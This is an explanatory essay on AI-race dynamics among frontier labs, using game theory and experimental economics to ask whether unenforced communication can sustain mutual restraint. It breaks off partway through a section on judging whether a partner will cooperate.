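# Does direct communication among a few powerful actors sustain restraint in AI races?

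## Why would rivals who want to slow down keep racing, and what could talking change?

In an AI race, companies or states hurry to build more powerful artificial intelligence before their rivals do. The companies leading the current race are called frontier labs, and the best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI. During 2026 many of the people who run or work in these labs began saying that the race is going too fast. In July *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that the labs must improve their models more slowly so that work on safety can keep up. Within nine hours Elon Musk of SpaceXAI,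 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had publicly agreed, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). The labs call this pacing, but a more general word is restraint, which means deliberately developing more powerful AI more slowly than one could.

The same people say that no lab can slow down alone. The employees' statement describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company and each country not to slow down unilaterally. The Associated Press article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) points out that nothing physical stops a lab from slowing. But the labs compete on the strength of their models, Anthropic and OpenAI have both been heading for very large stock-market listings, and the White House does not want to lose its lead over China. The proposals therefore depend on mutual action. Anthropic took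 one of Amodei's three steps by itself, giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but limits on speed wait for coordination among companies and then among governments. The rivals need some way of relying on one another, and the easiest one available is conversation. Game theorists were arguing over how much conversation can do between parties who each gain by cheating long before there were any AI labs.

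### A game with two labs

Suppose two labs, A and B, each choose whether to hold back or race, without seeing the other's choice. The numbers in the table stand for everything a lab cares about, from profit to safety, and A's number comes first.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and since the table is symmetrical, the same is true of B. So both race and get 1, though both would prefer the 3 they would get if they both held back. The regrets that lab leaders voiced in 2026 could therefore be sincere, and the race would still continue.

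This is a prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both would do better if both cooperated than if neither did. It is the smallest example of a social dilemma, which has the same conflict between individual and shared interests but can involve more parties. Not cooperating, which here means racing, is called defecting.

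Suppose the two labs can talk before they choose. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send and bind nobody. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin 1996) gives two tests for such a message when it is about what the speaker plans to do. The message is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if the speaker has a reason to carry out the plan once the listener believes it. "I'm going to Eatery 2" passes both tests when the speaker wants company at dinner, so saying it solves the problem of where to meet.

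"We will hold back" fails both. B wants A to hold back whatever B itself plans to do, because A's restraint earns B 3 extra points if B holds back and 4 if B races. And once A believes the promise, B does better by breaking it. The agreement would fail even if A trusted B completely, since A's best reply to a rival who is certain to hold back is to race. A conditional promise, to hold back if the other does too, fails for the same reason, because racing against a rival who holds back still earns 5 points and joining in the restraint earns only 3. In standard theory, cheap talk changes nothing in a one-shot game, which is played only once.

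The table leaves out the future, the consequences of breaking a promise, and each lab's doubts about what the other wants. Talking could influence the labs' choices through each of these.

### When the labs meet again

In a repeated game, the same players meet round after round, so each can respond to what the others did earlier. Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a lab puts on the next round relative to the current one. It is low if the lab is impatient or thinks the game may end soon. Suppose both labs follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which they hold back until either one races, and then both race in every later round.

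A lab that keeps to the rule gets 3 in every round, for a weighted total of 3/(1 − *w*). A lab that races now gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a weighted total of 5 + *w*/(1 − *w*). The totals are equal when *w* = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. When *w* is 0.8, keeping to the rule is worth 15 and racing is worth 9. When *w* is 0.3, keeping to the rule is worth about 4.3 and racing about 5.4, so the bargain fails.

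Racing in every round is also stable, however much weight the labs put on the future, because a lab that holds back against a rival who always races loses a point. Two patient labs could therefore race for years even though mutual restraint would also be stable. Someone has to propose the switch. Farrell and Rabin consider two firms that have been competing on output, where one tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The proposal is self-committing, since a firm that expects its rival to follow the trigger rule does best by following it too. It is not self-signaling, because a firm that plans to cheat would also like its rival to cut output, if only for one period. Farrell and Rabin nonetheless doubt that such talk is harmless, and they note that antitrust law likewise treats price discussions between competitors as suspect.

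The calculation makes two assumptions that are weak for AI labs. The first is that the other lab notices a defection after one round. If the racing stays hidden for two rounds, the defector collects 5 twice, and the weight needed rises from 0.5 to about 0.71; with three hidden rounds it is about 0.79. The second is that later rounds will matter. A lab that expects the next generation of models to settle the contest puts little weight on what its rival does afterwards, so the threat to race for ever does not deter it.

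### The price of a broken promise

Suppose again that there is only one round, but that a lab loses *c* if it promises restraint and then races while its rival keeps its word. The loss might be the chief executive's shame, or the departure of employees who joined because of the promise. The lone racer now gets 5 − *c*, and the other payoffs stay the same. If *c* is less than 2, racing still gives a higher payoff and the dilemma remains. If *c* is more than 2, a lab does best to hold back when its rival holds back.

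The game is then a stag hunt, in which a player does best by cooperating if confident enough that the other will cooperate, and by not cooperating otherwise. The name comes from two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a rabbit alone. Both labs racing is still a stable outcome, because a lab whose rival races gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. If a lab thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back gives it 3*p* on average and racing gives it (5 − *c*)*p* + (1 − *p*), so holding back is better when *p* is greater than 1/(*c* − 1). With *c* = 3, the lab must think its rival is more likely than not to hold back. With *c* = 2.2, it must be about 83 per cent sure.

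Talk seems well suited to raising that confidence, but the game theorist Robert Aumann raised an objection, which Farrell and Rabin discuss. With *c* = 3, a lab that has already decided to race gets 2 if its rival holds back and 1 if its rival races. It will therefore say "we will hold back", just as an honest lab would, so the promise can't be used to distinguish them. Farrell and Rabin accept the objection's force but still suspect that talk would "do a good deal" to help the hunters in a stag hunt cooperate. In the two-lab game, the objection disappears only when *c* is more than 4, because a lab that meant to race would then prefer its rival to race too.

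Farrell and Rabin remark that people who play the prisoner's dilemma for moderate stakes behave as if it were a coordination game, each wanting to cooperate if the other does, even though defecting would earn them more. These are people playing for their own money, so the finding on its own is little evidence of how a company would behave.

Danger can turn the dilemma into a stag hunt even if neither lab has a conscience. Suppose that racing by either lab brings an expected loss *d* on both. The lone racer then gets 5 − *d*, which is worse than the 3 from joint restraint once *d* exceeds 2. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) similarly argues that a race between states for superintelligence is so dangerous that it is better modelled as a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt. The political scientist Robert Jervis had earlier modelled arms races between wary states both as a prisoner's dilemma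 and as a stag hunt, as *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) recounts. But shared danger does less than conscience to make a promise credible. However large *d* is, a lab that intends to race is still 4 points better off if its rival holds back, so it has a reason to lie.

### Knowing what the other side intends

So far we have assumed that each lab knows the other's payoffs. In practice, lab A cannot tell whether lab B would mind breaking a promise, and a little doubt can lead many labs to race. Say that one lab in ten would race whatever happened. A lab with *c* = 2.1 needs to be 91 per cent sure that its rival will hold back, but it can be at most 90 per cent sure, so it races. If labs like that make up another tenth, no lab can be more than 80 per cent sure, and labs with *c* = 2.2 race too. Each group that races gives the remaining labs more reason to doubt their rivals, so racing spreads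 to labs that would have been glad to hold back.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model two players who must decide at the same moment whether to acquire new weapons. Each player almost certainly likes it best if neither arms, but would arm if he expected the other to. There is a small chance that a player is of a type that always prefers to arm, and neither player can see the other's type. Under some conditions, an arms race is certain in the only equilibrium, meaning the only pair of strategies that neither player would abandon alone. But if the always-arming type is rare enough, letting the players exchange messages first, known as cheap talk, creates an equilibrium in which the probability of an arms race is close to zero.

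The result is striking because the messages are free and bind nobody. It shows that talking makes a good outcome possible, but not that the players will reach it. Farrell and Rabin point out that ignoring all talk as babble is always consistent with rational play, though they think people who share a language rarely do so.

Some of the AI researchers who spoke up in 2026 seem to have had this use of talk in mind. John Schulman, chief scientist of the company Thinking Machines, said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* because it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is stronger than agreement because it requires that everybody knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. A nervous player in a stag hunt lacks this kind of knowledge.

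### Which game are the labs in?

Most public discussion assumes the payoffs in the first table. The assumption is in the headline of a July 2026 Axios article, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes it as central to the views of people who want their own side to race to artificial general intelligence. The paper rejects it, arguing that racing adds to the risks, brings less benefit than its supporters expect, and makes the opponent more likely to race.

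The situation could also be worse than a prisoner's dilemma, because rivals may not gain from mutual restraint. In the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players get 2 each per round and two safe players get only 1. The dilemma arises only over the whole race, as unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe can expect 59 each, while two who are always unsafe can expect 68 multiplied by their chance of avoiding the loss. Mutual safety is therefore better only if the risk is above about 13 per cent, and players who think it is lower have no reason to negotiate restraint.

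In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) also find that the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. In their model, two profit-maximising firms choose a development speed between zero and one at every moment, while safety advances at a fixed speed *g* below one. Whenever the leading firm is ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate β. When the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), lasting restraint is not an equilibrium. Between that threshold and (1 − *g*)α, both lasting restraint and all-out racing are equilibria. Above (1 − *g*)α, all-out racing by both firms is no longer an equilibrium. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

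One of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, with a hazard of 0.9, shows why a firm may not slow down alone. A firm with a small lead that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, against 0.3448 if it races at once. Yet both firms would prefer the outcome in which both pace. The model doesn't include communication, but talking would help most in this middle band, because each firm would hold back if it expected the other to do the same. In the lowest band, talking without penalties would not help. The model also supports the worry about hidden racing. If firms see each other's progress only when a new AI model is deployed, a firm that cheats can build up a lead in the meantime, and in the middle band pacing may survive only if that delay is short.

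### What experiments can settle

Talking can matter in theory, but the theory doesn't predict how much. Experimenters have therefore put people into social dilemmas for real money and let some of the groups talk. They mostly use the prisoner's dilemma, played once or repeatedly, and two games for larger groups. In a public goods game, players divide money between themselves and a common pot that benefits everyone. For example, four people each hold 10 dollars, and every dollar put in the pot is doubled and split equally among the four. A giver gets back only 50 cents of each dollar given, but all four double their money if everyone gives everything. In a common-pool resource game, players draw on a shared resource, such as a fishing ground, that yields less when they overuse it.

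Economists have gone into these experiments with opposite expectations. Some expect people who can talk to settle on an arrangement that is good for all of them, while others doubt that anyone will tell the truth when lying is free. Farrell and Rabin think both are wrong. Another view is that talk works only with support, above all from verification (observing whether a party does what it promised) and sanctions (penalties that players or an authority impose on someone who breaks an agreement). Amodei's plan is closer to this view, since he calls the embedded evaluators the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable.

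The three views lead to different predictions. If talk is useless, groups that can talk should defect about as often as groups that cannot. If talk is enough, the cooperation it produces should survive higher stakes and larger groups, even when nobody is checking. If talk needs support, people should make promises readily and keep them for a while, but cooperation should then decay wherever cheating brings large gains and goes undetected.

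## How much does talking raise cooperation in experiments?

Since the late 1950s, experimenters have compared groups that are allowed to talk with groups that are not, and on average the groups that talk cooperate more. The size of the gain is less settled. A 2024 estimate is less than half of one from 2010, though the same researcher worked on both.

### The average effect

*Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) is a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It covers prisoner's dilemma experiments from 1958 to 1992 and compares their results with what purely self-interested players would do. The self-interest model usually got the results wrong, and it did worst on the role of language. *Understanding the Black Box of Communication in a Common-Pool Resource Field Experiment* (Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas, 2017) notes that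 the effect of communication remained after Sally controlled for 23 other features of the experiments.

*Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, 2010) pooled 45 comparisons and found that communication raised average cooperation by 1.01 standard deviations, a measure of effect size written *d*. A standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person is from the group's average. Psychologists usually call a *d* of 0.2 small and 0.8 large.

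Suppose that people who cannot talk put an average of 40 dollars out of 100 into the common pot, with a standard deviation of 25 dollars. A *d* of 1.01 means that people who can talk put in about 65 dollars. If contributions in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen talker gives more than a randomly chosen non-talker about 76 times in 100, where 50 would mean no effect. Balliet found a *d* of 1.21 for face-to-face discussion, which corresponds to about 80 times in 100, and a *d* of only 0.46 for written messages, which corresponds to about 63.

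*Institutions and cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024) tested nine features of social dilemmas and found that communication and sanctions raised cooperation the most. It used far more data than Balliet's earlier work and found a much smaller effect of communication. The supplement gives a *d* of 0.46 from 191 comparisons in 76 studies, which is what Balliet had earlier found for written messages alone.

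Part of the drop may be due to the types of communication studied. The 2024 analysis included any experiment that compared players who could communicate with players who could not, even if messages went only one way, and one-way messages seem to have little effect. When Jin and colleagues compared cooperation rates across studies, two-way communication was associated with much more cooperation than one-way communication, which did not differ significantly from no communication.

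The results also vary widely. The 95 per cent prediction interval, the range where the effect in a new experiment would probably fall, runs from −0.69 to 1.62. If the effects follow a bell curve, talking would have no effect on cooperation or reduce it in roughly one new experiment in five.

Across 2,340 average cooperation rates from studies with 229,528 participants, the odds of cooperating were about 1.7 times as high when people were allowed to communicate. At that ratio, if 40 per cent of people cooperate without talking, about 53 per cent would cooperate when they can talk.

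In one of the 2024 results, talking helped more when the players' interests conflicted more sharply. This fits poorly with the theory of cheap talk, in which talk is most likely to work when interests mostly coincide. Jin and colleagues measured the conflict with an index called *K*, which is the gain from joint cooperation over joint defection, divided by the gap between the best and worst payoffs. A low *K* means a sharp conflict. In the two-lab game above, *K* is (3 − 1)/(5 − 0), or 0.4. Each rise of 0.1 in *K* went with a fall of about 0.1 in *d*. A possible reason is that people cooperate more anyway when their interests are close, which leaves less for talk to add. The experiments give no sign that talk stops working when the temptation to defect is strong relative to the shared gain.

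### Five minutes of conversation

*Communication and Free-Riding Behavior* (Isaac and Walker, 1988) studied talk in a public goods game. Earlier work had shown that when silent groups repeat such games, contributions fall towards zero because people free-ride, keeping their own money while sharing in what others give. When players could discuss anything except threats and side payments, groups came significantly closer to the best outcome for everyone.

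*Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments* (Bochet, Page and Putterman, 2002) compared conversation with two weaker kinds of contact. The players were Brown University undergraduates in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 10 experimental dollars and divided them between a personal account and a group account. Each dollar in the group account paid 40 cents to every member, so the giver lost 60 cents and the group as a whole gained 60.

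Each player earned 16 in a round if all four gave everything, and 10 if nobody gave anything. If one player gave nothing while the other three gave everything, that player earned 22 and the others earned 12 each. After every round the players saw what each of the others had given, but the computer reshuffled the letters identifying them, so nobody could follow one person from round to round.

Some groups could not communicate. Others met face to face for five minutes before the first round and never spoke again. The chat groups used an anonymous online chat room before rounds 1, 4 and 7. In the remaining groups, players could only type numbers. Before every round they posted contributions they might make, which they could revise until time ran out. The table gives the average contribution out of 10.

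| Round | No communication | Face to face, once | Chat, three times | Numbers, every round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.29 | 10 | 9.33 | 6.57 |
| 3 | 6.79 | 10 | 7.75 | 6.07 |
| 4 | 5.65 | 10 | 9.42 | 4.84 |
| 6 | 4.81 | 10 | 6.92 | 4.82 |
| 7 | 4.54 | 10 | 9.00 | 3.98 |
| 9 | 2.33 | 9.06 | 7.83 | 3.39 |
| 10 | 1.94 | 7.81 | 5.21 | 1.95 |
| All ten | 4.75 | 9.62 | 8.14 | 4.68 |

Five minutes of talking doubled contributions. In six of the first seven rounds, every player who had met the others in person contributed everything. These groups earned an average of 15.77 per round, close to the maximum of 16, while groups that did not talk earned 12.85.

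Exchanging typed numbers did not change cooperation on average. Some groups used the numbers to settle on high contributions, but in others players posted misleading ones to exploit anyone who believed them. Farrell and Rabin's analysis gives a reason to expect this, since a player who plans to defect also wants the others to cooperate.

Chat worked much better than numerical announcements, although both were anonymous and unenforceable. About a quarter of the game-related messages were about the best strategy. Most of the rest were commitments to the common plan, such as "I'm with you, A.", or remarks to keep up morale. Why people honour such commitments is a separate question, but the failure of the numerical announcements suggests that announcing an intention is not enough.

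### One conversation or many

The face-to-face groups talked only once, but they cooperated almost perfectly for seven rounds before their cooperation slipped. Even in the tenth round, when no one could retaliate against defectors, 25 of the 32 players contributed everything they had. By then, the average contribution in the silent groups had fallen below 2.

Contributions in the chat groups were less steady. They dropped in the rounds just before the second and third chats and recovered afterwards. Bochet and colleagues suspect that some players defected then because they expected the next chat to restore cooperation. One player went from giving 10 to giving nothing just before a chat, then begged the others to believe it had been a typing error. So a promise of further talks can restore cooperation but also make cheating look less risky. After the last chat, contributions fell from 9.00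 in round 7 to 8.96, 7.83 and finally 5.21.

The meta-analyses differ on whether more frequent talk raises cooperation more. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas report that Sally found significantly more cooperation with more frequent discussion. Balliet found no significant difference between talk before a repeated game and talk during it, but with only 45 comparisons split between the two, that analysis could easily have missed a moderate advantage for repeated talk.

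Cooperation does not collapse as soon as people stop talking. In a more complex common-pool game, groups also kept their better harvests after they lost the ability to communicate. In the Brown experiment, cooperation seems to decline mainly because players know the last round is approaching. AI labs have no announced last round, but a lab that thinks the race is nearly decided is in much the same position as a player in round ten.

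### Faces, voices and screens

Balliet found a large gap between face-to-face and written communication, but the Brown experiment casts some doubt on it. The chat groups gave 15 per cent less than the face-to-face groups, but the difference was significant only at the 10 per cent level. Without one chat group that did badly, it was not significant at any conventional level. The version of the paper published in 2006 describes chat as "almost as efficient" as meeting in person. The comparison slightly favours chat, though, because the chat groups had three conversations and the face-to-face groups had one.

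Other experimenters found bigger differences. Bochet and colleagues report that Frohlich and Oppenheimer's e-mail groups gave 24 per cent less than groups that met. Group members can read e-mails in different orders and lose track of the discussion, whereas everyone in a chat room sees the same running conversation. Bochet and colleagues also describe an experiment by Brosig, Ockenfels and Weimann in which a video conference raised cooperation about as much as sitting at the same table, but an audio link raised it only slightly above the level without communication. Brosig and colleagues concluded that people need to see each other's faces.

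The chat room is a counterexample, though perhaps an imperfect one, because the Brown students all sat in one room and could see the 15 others, even if they did not know which of them were in their group. Brosig and colleagues kept their players apart. Knowing that the others were real people nearby may have had some of the same effect as seeing faces in a video call.

For lab leaders, it matters whether they talk with rivals or only make statements about them. A public endorsement, such as the other labs' heads gave Amodei's proposal, is closer to a one-way message than to a conversation, so Balliet's figure of 1.21 would be a poor guide to how much such statements can achieve.

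### Villagers who share a forest

Because undergraduates in a computer room have no shared resource to lose, Juan Camilo Cardenas ran common-pool resource games in rural Colombia with people who live from firewood, timber and hunting. Lopez and Villamayor-Tomas later analysed 15 of these groups, each with eight players.

In every round, each player privately chose how many months, from zero to eight, to spend extracting from an imaginary forest. The group earned the most if everyone chose one month. If all the players cared only about their own earnings, they would each choose six. The groups first played seven to ten rounds with their backs to each other and without talking. They then played seven to ten more, with five minutes of free conversation before each one. A monitor announced only the group's total, so players couldn't tell how much any other player had taken.

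The ideal total was 8 months of extraction from the forest, and the selfish total was 48. Across the 15 groups, extraction averaged 34.2 months in the silent rounds and 27.3 in the rounds with talk, a drop of about a quarter of the distance to the ideal. Extraction fell in 13 groups and rose in the other two. The fall was statistically significant in eight groups, or seven by the usual 5 per cent standard. One group went from 28.1 months to 8.8, close to the ideal. Since the silent rounds always came first, practice with the game could also account for some of the change.

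The villagers also extracted less in rounds with more proposals for a specific limit, such as one or two months each. They extracted slightly more in rounds with more general proposals to take less. These are correlations, and the second is weak, but they suggest that a group gains little by agreeing to take less without agreeing on an amount.

*Effectiveness of Communication and Regulation in Local Commons* describes experiments in the same country with people who use a local commons. Communication made the groups more efficient. A government regulation improved efficiency more at first, but after a few rounds efficiency fell back to the level of groups that could not talk.

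Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, had 216 villagers in northern Namibia play a single round of a public goods game in groups of four. Each player had 10 coins, and the experimenters doubled whatever went into the pot. The average payout was more than a local day's wage. On average, players who could not talk gave 3.31 coins, and players who could discuss the game gave 5.46. Those who talked about farming before they knew about the game gave 4.14.

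Talking raised cooperation by 65 per cent in a game played only once. The effect of a real discussion may be larger, because only 54 per cent of the players who could discuss the game said that they had coordinated their decisions. Both kinds of conversation helped mainly when the group members were not already friends or family.

In India, talk seems to have added less. In *Taking experiments to the field in indigenous communities*, Ghate, Ghate and Ostrom (2013) ran common-pool games in eight communities with long traditions of shared norms and mutual trust. Groups of five played ten rounds in silence and also played with a conversation before each round. According to Hoenow and Pourviseh, Ghate and colleagues argue that people who already trust each other can cooperate without communicating. Hoenow and Pourviseh's review finds that field results are more mixed than laboratory results.

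### Who the players were, and what they lacked

Many of the participants were students, but this is a smaller problem than it may seem. Jin and colleagues found no difference in how much students and non-students cooperate. Their comparison does not show whether talking raises cooperation equally in both groups, but villagers in Colombia and Namibia also cooperated more after talking, though the increase was smaller than among students at Brown.

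The sums in these experiments are small. A session at Brown lasted between an hour and an hour and three-quarters and paid about 25 dollars. Jin and colleagues found that cooperation differed only slightly between games for real rewards and games for hypothetical ones (*d* = 0.15), and the Namibian players had a day's wage at stake. Neither fact is much evidence about how people would decide whether to delay a product worth billions.

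If journals preferred experiments in which talk worked, publication bias would inflate the estimates, and small studies would typically report larger effects than big ones. Jin and colleagues ran two tests for this pattern on the communication experiments and neither was significant, but such tests easily miss bias when results vary as much as these do. The fall from 1.01 to 0.46 could mean that the early literature overstated the effect, but it could also reflect a larger share of one-way and written messages in the newer data.

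A more serious limitation is that the players had conditions that business rivals rarely have. Players at Brown could see every contribution as soon as a round ended. Players in the Colombian games saw only a total, and talking helped less there, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to attribute the gap to this. The players could also talk at no cost. Janssen, Tyson and Lee (2014), in *The effect of constrained communication and limited information*, point out that communication has a cost when people outside the lab share a resource, and that most experiments leave this out.

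The experiments usually compare groups that can talk with groups that cannot communicate at all. Heads of AI labs have always been able to call one another, and they have kept racing. A summit would therefore be a smaller change for them than the one the experiments test.

Most players in these games have the same money and gain the same from the common pot, so "everyone gives 10" is an obvious bargain. *Covenants before the swords* (Koch, Nikiforakis and Noussair, 2020) studied groups whose members benefit unequally from cooperation, where the most efficient arrangement and the most equal one can differ. Most of the groups that could talk still reached an agreement, but the bargain was harder to strike. A leading lab and one two months behind face the same difficulty, because an equal slowdown preserves the leader's advantage. The students and villagers were also each spending their own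 money and, unlike lab leaders, had no board, investors or staff who could overrule their promises afterwards.

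## Why do people keep promises that nobody enforces?

In the Brown University experiment, most players who had talked face to face still gave everything in the final round, when keeping a promise could earn them nothing, so self-interest does not explain their choice. Something in the conversation changed either what they wanted to do or what they expected of one another.

Researchers have proposed several explanations. Talking may turn strangers into a group whose members care about each other. It may remind people of a norm, a shared rule about how one ought to behave. Someone who makes a promise may feel guilty about disappointing a person who relied on it, or may simply dislike going back on their word. Or talking may only help people work out which partners are safe to cooperate with, without changing anyone's motives. These explanations lead to different predictions about when rivals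 will keep a promise, and experimenters have found ways to test them against each other.

### Getting acquainted

*Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) describes a 1977 experiment by Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee in which groups of eight played a single game for real money. Each player earned $2.50 if all eight cooperated and nothing if all eight defected, but any one player could gain $8 by defecting. Some groups could not talk. Others spent ten minutes on an irrelevant topic, estimating how many people in Eugene, Oregon, fell into various income brackets. A third set discussed the game but could not ask each other for commitments. In the last set, players discussed the game and then had to announce their choices in turn.

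Cooperation was 30 per cent when participants did not talk and 32 per cent when they talked about incomes. It was 72 per cent when they discussed the game, and 71 per cent when the experimenters also required public pledges. Ten minutes of getting to know each other therefore had almost no effect on cooperation, at least when participants talked about incomes.

The players took the game seriously. Some asked to leave by the back door to avoid those who had double-crossed them. In a trial run with public choices, the three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone.

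Later work also finds that mere acquaintance has little effect on cooperation. *Encouraging cooperation* (Mulford, Jackson and Svedsäter, 2008) reports that even trivial group labels can create some solidarity, but that this solidarity has a fairly weak effect on cooperation. Unrelated discussion did raise cooperation when it involved a joint task with real consequences. The paper attributes this to the task bringing a cooperative norm to mind.

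In 1988, Orbell, van de Kragt and Dawes compared group identity and promising as explanations for cooperation, and found that promises matter most when everyone in the group makes one. That makes sense if many people will cooperate only when they expect the others to, since anyone who hasn't promised may be planning to defect.

The required pledges of 1977 seem to contradict this, because every player promised and cooperation did not rise. Dawes points out that promising was the only sensible choice, whatever a player intended. A pledge that everyone has to make therefore doesn't show who will keep it.

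### Stating a rule

Promises are not the only thing that can raise cooperation. In two further experiments, in Santa Barbara and in Eugene, Dawes and colleagues did not let the players talk to each other, but an experimenter read them a 938-word sermon about group benefit, exploitation, ethics and whales. Cooperation rose to about the level of the groups that had discussed the game. Dawes concedes that the sermon mixed logic, social pressure, emotional appeal and a strong hint about what the experimenter wanted to see.

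*Leading by Words* (Koukoumelis, Levati and Weisser, 2009) tested whether communication raises contributions when group members cannot exchange promises. It used the same public goods game as the Brown experiment, with 25 units of money per player instead of 10. In some groups, one randomly chosen member could type a message to the other three, who could not reply. Contributions rose substantially. In the typical group with a message, the average contribution was the full 25, whether the writer could send a message before each of the ten rounds or only before the first. Messages also raised contributions in games that people played only once.

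This is in tension with the finding by Jin and colleagues that one-way communication is not significantly better than none. The content of the messages may explain some of the difference. The writers in Jena had up to four minutes to explain the game and propose a plan in their own words, and everyone knew that the whole group would read the same text. The players at Brown could type only numbers, with no explanation.

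Bicchieri (2002) argues in *Covenants without Swords* that conversation works mainly by bringing out social norms, and that group identity explains its effect less well. The sermon and the Jena messages fit that view. But a person who follows a rule of fair play may also feel bound by a promise, so norms do not make promises redundant.

### Guilt at letting someone down

Charness and Dufwenberg (2006), in *Promises and Partnership*, proposed that people keep promises to avoid the guilt of letting others down. This motive, which they call guilt aversion, depends on what the promiser thinks the other person expects.

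In their game, player A chooses whether to trust player B. If A declines, each gets 5 dollars. If A trusts B, B can either cooperate or take 14 dollars and leave A with nothing. Cooperating pays B 10 dollars and gives A a five-in-six chance of 12 dollars, decided by the roll of a die. If A ends up with nothing, A cannot tell whether B cheated or the roll was unlucky, so B has little reason to fear exposure.

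A expects 10 dollars if certain that B will cooperate, and 10*t* dollars if A thinks the chance is *t*. Guilt lowers B's payoff from cheating by *g* × 10*t*, where *g* is B's sensitivity to guilt and *t* is B's guess about A's confidence. Cheating is then worth 14 − 10*gt* to B and cooperating is worth 10, so B cooperates when *gt* is above 0.4. A player with *g* = 0.8 would cheat a partner who seemed 40 per cent confident and cooperate with one who seemed 60 per cent confident. In this theory, a promise works by raising the other person's expectations, which makes breaking it more painful.

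Without messages, 44 per cent of B players cooperated. When B could first send A a written note, 67 per cent did, and the share of pairs in which A trusted and B cooperated rose from 20 to 50 per cent. Notes from A to B, which could ask for B's cooperation but not promise it, had no such effect. In a second version, where A gave up 7 dollars instead of 5 by trusting, notes from B still raised B's cooperation from 25 to 49 per cent.

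Across both versions, 38 of the 48 B players who promised to cooperate did so (79 per cent), compared with 33 per cent of the 43 who wrote something else or nothing. As the theory predicts, the B players who cooperated also believed that the A players expected more of them. In the first version with notes from B, those who cooperated guessed on average that A players put the chance of cooperation at 73 per cent, while those who did not cooperate guessed 45 per cent.

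The players did not keep their promises just to look good to the experimenters. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a repeat of the experiment under double-blind conditions, which were meant to keep players from worrying about what an outsider might think. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

The link to expectations is less certain. Players who promised thought A was about 63 per cent confident that they would cooperate, compared with 55 per cent for players who did not promise. An 8-point difference in beliefs is a weak explanation for a 46-point difference in behaviour. Players who already meant to cooperate may also have assumed that others could tell, in which case the intention produced the belief.

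### Keeping one's own word

In *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?*, Vanberg (2008) switched partners after the participants made promises. This separated guilt about disappointing someone's expectations from a preference for keeping one's word for its own sake.

The 192 students in Jena played eight rounds, never meeting the same person twice. In each round, two players exchanged short typed messages, and then the computer chose one of them to decide how to split the money. The decider had the same choice as player B above, in euros. In half of the pairs, the computer replaced the other player with somebody from a different pair before the decision. The decider knew about the switch, but the new partner did not. Deciders could also read the new partner's earlier conversation, and nearly all of them did.

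A new partner who had received a promise from someone else had as much reason to hope for cooperation as a partner who had received one from the decider. If people keep promises to avoid disappointing others, deciders should have cooperated equally often with both, but they did not.

| | Own chat partner | New partner, promised by someone else | New partner, promised by nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
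| **Decider had promised** | 73% | 54% | 52% |
| **Decider had not promised** | 52% | 54% | 56% |

Deciders understood that other people's promises had raised their new partners' hopes. On a scale from 0 to 1, deciders who had made a promise themselves put a new partner's expectation of cooperation at 0.76 if that partner had received a promise, and at 0.62 if not. Yet they cooperated at almost the same rate in both cases, 54 and 52 per cent. Only a decider's own promise to that person made a difference, raising cooperation to 73 per cent among those who kept their partner. Chance decided who kept their partner, so the gap between 73 and 54 per cent cannot arise because nicer people make more promises.

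In the lower left cell, deciders who had chatted without promising treated their own partners no better than they treated strangers. People who avoid promising may be less cooperative to begin with, but there is no sign here that conversation alone created a bond.

Vanberg's result does not rule out guilt about expectations. Within each condition, deciders who thought their partners expected more still cooperated more. Guilt could explain this, but so could the same reversal of cause and effect that is a problem for the earlier experiment. Vanberg also notes that people may well feel guilty when they break a promise, and that the dispute is over what causes the guilt.

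### Reading the other player

All of this concerns the person who makes the promise, but the person who hears it also has to decide whether to believe it. *The Sources of the Communication Gap* (He, Offerman and van de Ven, 2015) measured how much of the gain from talking comes from each side. Pairs of Dutch students played a prisoner's dilemma once. Each got 8 euros if both cooperated and 4 if both defected. If only one defected, that player got 12 and the other got nothing.

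Every player met their partner either before or after choosing, so all had the same prospect of being recognised later. The versions differed in whether players met before choosing and in what they could say. In one version, they could talk for two minutes but could not say anything that might turn out to be a lie, such as "I promise to choose X." Players also estimated, from 0 to 100, how likely their partner was to cooperate. The last column of the table shows how much higher these estimates were for partners who cooperated than for partners who defected. Perfect judgement would score 100 and guessing would score 0.

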